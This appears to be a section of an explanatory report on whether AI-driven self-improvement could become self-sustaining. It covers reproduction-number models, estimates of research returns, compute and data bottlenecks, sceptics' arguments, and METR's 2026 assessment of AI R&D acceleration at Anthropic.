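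An AI system's good idea does not automatically make the next system better. Someone or something has to test it, combine it with other changes, train a new model and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these steps in a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people each infected person infects:

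*reproduction number = χa ÷ σ*

- *a* is the gain: how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives the whole development process and reaches the next system.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized. The improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes research 1% less productive. The reproduction number is 1.5% divided by 1%, or 1.5, so the improvement more than makes up for the ideas it used. Jones's equation with fully automated research is a special case in which the gain is λ, all of it is realized, and research gets harder at the rate β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is *r*.

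Suppose one of two identical companies has a lucky breakthrough that puts it 1% ahead. If the reproduction number is below 1, its lead shrinks over time, because it has already used up easier ideas and its better AI does not fully compensate. If the number is above 1, the lead grows, because the better AI speeds up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down.

The threshold therefore depends on the whole research system, including its staff, chips and procedures, and not on the AI model alone. In the example above, a company where only a fifth of the gain survived would have a reproduction number of 0.6, even if it used the same model. It could cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting what its AI systems produce.

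People could still be involved at that point. Burtsev notes that a process with a lot of human participation can pass on most of the gain if people evaluate and integrate AI's work efficiently, while a highly autonomous process can pass on very little if its results keep failing tests. This is one reason the levels of ability that Good, Hall and others proposed could not have settled the question, even if someone had known how to measure them.

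In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number crosses 1 in this way. The potential gain, *a*, stays constant, but the fraction that gets through, χ, rises from one half towards one as AI improves. The reproduction number starts at 0.75 and peaks only slightly above 1 before the growing difficulty of research brings it down. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured *a* or χ at a real company.

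More chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. They help a company find improvements faster, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster. In the equation for fully automated research, extra chips raise the constant in front but don't change λ or β.

If the company in the slowing case above, with *r* at 0.7, suddenly got enough chips to work ten times as fast, its first doubling of efficiency would take two weeks instead of 4.5 months. But each doubling would still take 35% longer than the one before, so after a little over a year, when efficiency had risen about 250-fold, the company would be roughly back to its original pace. To stay above that pace, it would need more chips.

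An exception arises when AI systems have good ideas but must wait for chips to test them, because more chips would then let a larger share of the gains through. Burtsev accepts that computing power can raise the reproduction number in this way, or by strengthening AI's contribution to research. More staff could presumably do the same if reviewing AI's work were the main delay.

### Crossing the threshold together

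AI companies learn from each other through published papers, shared software, products they can study and researchers who change jobs. An improvement at one laboratory can therefore speed up research at another, whose results may then help the first. Burtsev shows that this exchange can push a group of laboratories over the threshold even if none of them could cross it alone.

Two laboratories can sustain a feedback loop together even if neither could alone. If each unit of improvement at a laboratory leads its own research to produce another 0.8 units in the next round, that laboratory is below the threshold on its own. But if each laboratory also gains 0.3 units from every unit of improvement at the other, and both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, 1.21 in the round after that, and so on.

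For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each laboratory. The group's reproduction number, here 1.1, is the table's spectral radius, the factor by which improvements eventually multiply each round.

The exchange has to go both ways. If the second laboratory learns from the first but gives nothing back, the first is still at 0.8, so its improvements die away, and the improvements they set off at the second eventually die away too. A company therefore gets closer to the threshold if its competitors publish improvements it can use, but not if they only copy it, however many of them there are.

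Burtsev compares three invented research environments that start from the same capability. He marks two later levels: AGI, meaning broad competence across many tasks, and a much higher level he calls ASI.

| Research environment | Research effort | Years until first AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange among three groups | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
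| Competition between global blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The competing blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first. The open groups put in a third less effort but then get from AGI to ASI faster, because they share more of their improvements with each other. None of the three open groups is above the threshold by itself at the start. The dates are not forecasts, since Burtsev picked the strengths of the links by hand and gave the environments different delays. But the simulations do show that total effort can be a poor guide to how close a research system is to the threshold.

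### How long each round takes

Crossing the threshold does not determine how fast progress is afterwards. In Burtsev's model, if research is otherwise extremely fast, a small lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the lead grows by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, however many chips a company has. To go faster, the company needs a higher reproduction number or a shorter cycle.

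Ord's point about generation time also applies to the equations above, which treat improvement as continuous. Their infinities disappear if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however large the gains. Growth can still be extremely fast. If *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A²*, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fifth round. If the same rule worked continuously, *A* would reach infinity in the time that one round takes.

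The same change affects Chan and colleagues' example. Suppose improvements come in rounds of three months, about as long as a training run. The first round raises efficiency by 59%, which matches a doubling time of 4.5 months. After that, the percentage gain per round grows in proportion to *A^0.39*, as before.

| Months since start | Efficiency with continuous improvement | Efficiency with three-month rounds |
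|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | about 80 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | about 2,400 |

The two versions are nearly the same for the first year. They then diverge because AI can use each tiny improvement immediately in the continuous version but has to wait for the next round in the other. The version with rounds never reaches infinity, but it outgrows every exponential because its growth factor rises from 1.6 in the first round to 6.8 in the eighth and keeps rising, while an exponential's factor stays constant.

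Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is rare in continuous equations. If *dA/dt* is proportional to *A^p*, any *p* above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. Ord finds exceptions, such as a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of *A*, which could happen if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. But a small change in the equation can turn an exception into exponential growth or growth to infinity. If rounds can't get arbitrarily short, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal result of a strong loop.

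Ord also proves that *A* becomes infinite in finite time if and only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. This example assumes that research does not get harder, which amounts to setting β to zero.

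Ord's condition requires more than each round being shorter than the last. If the nth round took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds would become arbitrarily short, but their total length would grow without limit. In Forethought's report, Eth and Davidson suggest that AI companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might make training three times as fast and leave a factor of ten for a better model. They write that if every run were somewhat faster than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. That would help progress accelerate, but by itself it would not satisfy Ord's condition.

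Bigger gains can't make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. If the length of round *n* falls in proportion to 1/*n*, *A* stays finite at any finite time, even if every round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If the length falls slightly faster, in proportion to 1/*n*^1.01, *A* reaches infinity in finite time, even if round *n* adds just 1/*n*.

The doubling time depends on both how long each round takes and how much it achieves. In the example with three-month rounds, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to about one month by the eighth round and would keep falling towards zero, although no round ever gets shorter. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore a sign that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity.

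Ord finds it quite plausible that, in practice, each round will improve AI by a roughly constant percentage while the rounds shorten towards some minimum length. For example, if each round raises efficiency by 50% and rounds shorten from a year to a month, annual growth rises from 50% to about 130-fold. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, the acceleration ends, but efficiency keeps growing at the new rate until something else slows it down.

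## Would diminishing returns or bottlenecks stop it from starting?

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and nothing else holds the research back. Both conditions are in doubt. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the number of AI researchers. Research also needs experiments, data and time, which extra researchers can't supply by themselves.

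### Ideas that get harder to find

In many industries, each researcher now achieves less than researchers used to. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing a field's rate of improvement by the research effort that went into it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

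AI research may get harder in the same way, as sceptics expect, but that does not imply an *r* below 1. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers is a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, or an *r* of about 5. Chip progress still didn't explode, because denser chips did not produce more chip designers. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, growth would have slowed with a fixed number of researchers, so any acceleration must come from an additional feedback loop.

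For the US economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an *r* of roughly a third. Because *r* varies so much between fields, an estimate for AI has to come from AI research itself.

### Estimates of *r* for AI

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made such estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They fitted Jones's equation to the number of papers published in each field, a stand-in for research effort, and to estimates of how fast the field's software had improved.

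The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.069 to 3.212, while the intervals for the other two fields are 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708. The data for those fields are therefore compatible with either accelerating progress or progress that fizzles out.

The intervals are wide because *r* is roughly a ratio of two growth rates, and nobody knows either rate well. If the number of papers doubles every year and efficiency grows by a factor of between 1.6 and 4, *r* could be anything from 0.7 to 2. The intervals also assume that Jones's equation is right and that the number of papers is a good measure of effort, so the real uncertainty is larger.

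Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't rely on papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Computing power took up about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

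Several biases affect these estimates, in both directions:

- Papers in one field miss ideas from elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers similarly miss academic research. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise *r*.
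- The efficiency figure for language models covers pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. It leaves out later gains, such as those from training models to reason at length before answering. Counting them would probably raise *r* too.
- Researchers and computing power grew together, so the data can't easily show how much progress came from each. Paper counts implicitly give researchers all the credit. In a software-driven explosion, only the number of researchers would grow, so this bias makes *r* look too high.

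Some of the measured progress may not have come from research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models and added estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest was due to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to Transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used.

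An advantage of this kind makes measured efficiency rise whenever companies train larger models, even if nobody discovers anything. If the stock of chips were fixed, that source of progress would disappear. A new design could still bring a large gain at today's scale, but researchers would have to find it first.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company gets a million automated researchers but no more chips, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might get more out of each experiment by choosing and designing it better.

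Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' past choices to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing and researchers. If computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages and a company responds by using twice as much of it per employee, σ is 1. The higher σ is, the more readily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and with a fixed number of chips, total research effort can't rise above a certain level however many researchers there are.

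Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. As computing became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated a σ of 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of computing would lead a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. If that is right, limited computing would not prevent an explosion.

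They then assumed that a useful experiment must be close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

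We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate rests on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed σ, and it did.

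Whether there is a bottleneck then depends on how large experiments have to be. If a company can test ideas at a fixed size, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs grow together, so there is no bottleneck and an *r* above 1 is again enough, whatever σ is. But if experiments have to grow with the largest model, efficiency gains don't let the company run more of them, because that model also uses the better algorithms and still takes up the same share of the company's computing.

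Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, though small experiments may reveal little about other ideas. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu show that this one-off gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The condition would change if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

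Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which σ is exactly 1. More researchers always help, but only the part of research effort that comes from labour grows. They put that part at about a third, which effectively reduces *r* to a third of its value. Their central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to about 1.07.

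A bottleneck can prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow a great deal of progress. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that unlimited superintelligent researchers working with a fixed number of chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The calculation uses a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83.

That pace would not last. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, the speedup arrives all at once, and the pace then halves with each further doubling of efficiency. After about six months, progress would be back to its original pace, but efficiency would be 30 times as high, a gain that would have taken about 22 months without the speedup. That is a large jump, even though the feedback loop never sustains itself.

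### Too many researchers at once

Jones's equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden huge increase in researchers produces almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because even infinitely many copies of the best researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the benefit of research effort depends on how good the software already is. When effort is far ahead of the software, adding more does little until the software catches up. In a simple version, software can improve by at most 50% a month, however much effort is added. Progress would speed up until it reached that rate and then stay there, as in Ord's case where rounds stop getting shorter at one month. This would still be an explosion in the everyday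 sense. But Ho and Whitfill note that Trammell's equation is harder to fit to data, and nobody knows the real maximum.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is also sceptical about large groups of AI agents working in parallel. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to its own development but thinks friction will prevent a runaway process. He expects repetition and wasted effort to grow as companies add agents and computing power.

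Such losses are already part of λ, the exponent that describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ halves and the rate at which ideas get harder to find stays the same, *r* also halves. Past data come from human researchers, and automated ones could do better or worse. They can share everything they learn immediately, but copies of one model may have the same ideas. The million-researcher figures are therefore weak evidence of how much faster research would go.

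### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this delay. One is to use efficiency gains to shorten training, as Eth and Davidson also suggest. The other is to keep improving an existing model after its initial training, although some ideas only work if they are built into a model from the start. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either can help.

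As the earlier example with three-month rounds showed, such a wait slows an explosion but need not prevent it. The wait would stop an explosion, in the everyday sense, from starting only if rounds took so long or added so little that years of progress never happened within months.

### Running out of data

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Humans may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to systems better than they are.

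In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt a task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works when a computer can quickly check the answer. AI research partly shares this advantage, because an AI agent can change a program and measure whether it runs faster or learns better. Biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive physical experiments.

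The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this to be enough. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI went from poor to superhuman at mathematics within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research is similar. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months.

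One objection is that someone must first choose a measure that tracks intelligence and can't be gamed. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that such measures exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest where results take a lot of compute to check. Checking a proof takes little compute, but finding out whether a new training method works for the largest models may require training one. Patel's case therefore depends partly on how much small experiments reveal about the largest models, and the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu differ on the same point.

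Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. Ho and Whitfill had written that such a finding could make a software-driven explosion less likely. Patel draws the opposite conclusion, because most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter it and generate artificial data, which is ordinary work for machine learning researchers. If AI can do that work, improving data is also part of the software loop. His reply applies to pretraining on text and is weaker for skills that require new observations of the world.

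### Tasks that AI can't do

The work that still requires humans could also slow overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as an example, meaning that AI may be bad at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. More AI labour would then produce more code and experiments, but people would still have to choose between them.

Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace each other, with a company dividing people and chips among them to get the most research done. Under this assumption, making AI better at the tasks it already does helps less and less. The model covers only the chips that run automated researchers, and leaves out training and experiments. A company could therefore pass Tadepalli's test for starting an intelligence explosion and still be slowed by bottlenecks in training or experiments.

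How fast automation has to advance depends on *r*. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly, people do the rest, and research speeds up in proportion to the time saved. If *r* is 1.4, the share that needs people must fall by about 39% every time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. Starting from 10%, it would have to fall to about 6%, then below 4%. Progress accelerates if the share falls faster than this, and slows down if the share stops falling.

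The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then weakens because people, chips or data have become the main constraint. So even if measurements showed that progress was accelerating by itself, the acceleration might not last.

Automating other kinds of research could sustain the spurt. Better chips, for example, allow more experiments and more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. They add that there is no data on which tasks these will be or how much they will matter.

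### The sceptics' broader arguments

Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions. An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than humans, and he thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. He expects ideas to get harder to find, bottlenecks to appear and physical limits to slow improvement. He also argues that huge improvements in hardware and software have brought much smaller gains in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear improvements.

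His demand for evidence is reasonable, and much stronger for an explosion that goes far beyond human ability than for one that compresses a few years of progress. His argument from linear gains is less convincing, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. AI research would accelerate according to how much each gain in ability speeds up the next, and we can't learn that from chess ratings or weather forecasts.

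The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings, so improving a brain on its own achieves little. He argued that most human ability comes from civilisation, including language, books and tools, and that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

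Some of these arguments apply poorly to AI research. Automated researchers would work as a large community, start with most of civilisation's written knowledge and software, and mostly need computers, which they already have. Science's feedback loop was also weak because a discovery in physics did not create more physicists, whereas an improvement in AI can increase the number of automated researchers within days. Chollet's argument is stronger for abilities outside AI research. A system that excels at improving algorithms in a data centre might still need years of experience to run a factory or develop a drug.

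Ramez Naam's case draws on more recent data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economics writer Noah Smith summarises Naam's main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026):

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
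- Each increase in AI ability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress requires exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

The last of these looked weaker by November, when METR reported the speedup at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Smith cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

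The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports Naam's points about diminishing returns and cost. But the research cost of each doubling in chip density also rose, even though *r* was about 5. Rising costs show that progress would slow down if research effort stayed fixed, but not whether it would slow down if better AI kept adding to that effort.

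Naam's point about short tasks describes current systems, whose abilities are changing quickly. It is a good reason to think the loop is still weak, but not that it would stay weak after full automation. His estimate of the shortfall is also uncertain. He bases it on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calibration suggests a gap of less than a factor of two. Naam expects very rapid progress in any case, says he could be wrong, and calls for better data.

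### How small changes move the threshold

The evidence puts *r* somewhere around 1 or 2 and leaves the importance of experiments largely unknown. Whether fully automated research accelerates depends on both. The table combines them, using Ho and Whitfill's assumption that experiments account for two thirds of research effort. The rows differ in how many more useful experiments the same chips are assumed to run when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The other entries are effective values of *r*, and progress accelerates when this value is above 1.

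| Extra experiments from a 1% efficiency gain | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.75% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.90 |

With an *r* of 1.4, the threshold lies between the second and third rows. A company could cross it by learning to get reliable results from smaller experiments, even if its AI systems became no more capable. It could fall back below the threshold if new ideas began to require larger experiments.

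Experiments' share of research effort matters just as much. If efficiency gains provide no extra experiments, an *r* of 1.2 is enough to start an intelligence explosion only when that share is below 17%. For an *r* of 1.9, the limit is 47%. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share is 59% to 75%, based on how companies spend their research money.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, even with these obstacles. Someone who thinks experiments must grow with the largest models would give a much lower figure, and current data can't rule out either view.

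If the effective *r* is close to the threshold of 1, progress speeds up or slows down only gradually as efficiency rises. Suppose that with a fixed research effort, the pace of progress would halve every time efficiency doubled. After a thousandfold rise in efficiency, progress would be about a third slower than at the start of full automation if *r* were 0.93, about three times as fast if it were 1.17, and about 500 times as fast if it were 1.9.

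## How close are AI companies to the threshold now?

AI companies are probably still below the threshold, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. In September 2026, a group of economists roughly estimated that the feedback loop had a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both estimates can be right, since a loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself.

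### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues made the September calculation by putting numbers into their condition that *r × s* must be above 1. Here *s* is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. They split *s* into two steps, because better algorithms first make AI more capable, and more capable AI then adds to research. That leaves three factors, whose product must be above 1:

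- The returns to research effort, *r*. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale on which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The gain in research effort from more capable AI. They had almost no direct evidence for this factor, so they worked out how large it would have to be.

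With *r* at 1, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to 4.5 points, so research effort must rise by about 15% per point (nearer 17% with ordinary compounding). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive than the older one did.

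Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three factors, which measures the strength of the loop, is then about 0.56.

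The fourfold figure is the weakest part of this. It is the staff's own guess, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity, while the formula uses total research effort, which includes experiments. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and the number of experiments stays the same, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6. The estimated strength of the loop then falls to about 0.19, which would agree with the lower end of Naam's estimate that the loop has to become five to ten times stronger.

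The value of *r* could be wrong in the other direction. The tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates. In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI counted every stage of training and estimated a tenfold gain each year. The other estimate is a 2.5-fold gain for pretraining at the largest scale. The table shows how strong the loop would be with each of these values if research effort still tripled each year. The smaller productivity gains in the first two rows come from a METR survey of technical workers.

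| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one entry is above 1, and it uses the highest value of both uncertain quantities. Even that one may be too high, because research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, and faster growth in effort for the same progress means a lower *r*. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

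Cunningham and colleagues got the figure of 4.5 points per doubling by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing, so they also assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as extra computing does.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity rose by half over the first ten points and then climbed to four times its original level over the last six, the early points added about 4% each and the later ones about 18%, which is just over the threshold. So Anthropic could already have crossed the threshold even if the 9% average were exactly right.

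### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better data, most of which isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the main figures. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from August to October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team carried out about 15 staff interviews and studied Anthropic's internal figures for headcount, use of AI, benchmark scores and training compute. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the study, but METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

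METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

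When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The best models already get nearly everything right, so the scores can't show much further improvement.

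Much of the evidence for a faster trend comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newest internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference matters because a single jump might never be repeated.

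METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, and it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Progress has sped up for other reasons in the past. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

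Few people had expected so large an effect so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and forecasters with strong records whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. ECI scores rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubled pace of ECI gains would mean that growth in effective compute had roughly doubled, a large part of the way to tripling.

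Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to improve on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding without the redacted details.

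### Why a doubled pace is not enough

Neither staff nor chips stayed fixed at Anthropic, so METR's result can't show directly whether progress would keep speeding up if they did.

A one-off improvement can speed up progress temporarily. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, λ and β are both 1, and a new tool suddenly doubles research effort. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast. But the company then uses up the easier ideas faster, and the tool doesn't get better. A year later, progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before the tool arrived, and after two years it is almost back to its original pace.

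METR's figure covers about a year, and a one-off gain would have faded noticeably in that time. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, AI's contribution has probably kept growing. That is evidence of a feedback loop, but the loop could still be well below the threshold.

In a loop with a strength of 0.5, growth in staff and chips raises efficiency by some amount, the better AI that results adds half that amount, the improvement from that adds a quarter, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, is 2, so algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without AI. They keep improving at that pace as long as staff and chips keep growing as before, and slow down if that growth stops. With a strength of two thirds, they would improve three times as fast as without AI. The sum grows without limit only when the strength reaches 1.

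To apply this to Anthropic, we need to know how much faster its algorithms improved. That speedup is larger than the factor of 1.9 for capability as a whole, because capability comes from both algorithms and training compute, and growth in training compute did not speed up (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Algorithms therefore had to supply all of the extra progress. If the two had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates that algorithms improved two to three times as fast. In the simple loop above, that corresponds to a strength between a half and two thirds.

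Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 falls in that range, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the fourfold productivity gain is so uncertain. The simple loop also assumes that the pace has settled. If AI's contribution per point is still rising, the loop could be stronger, because a self-sustaining acceleration would also pass through a doubled pace.

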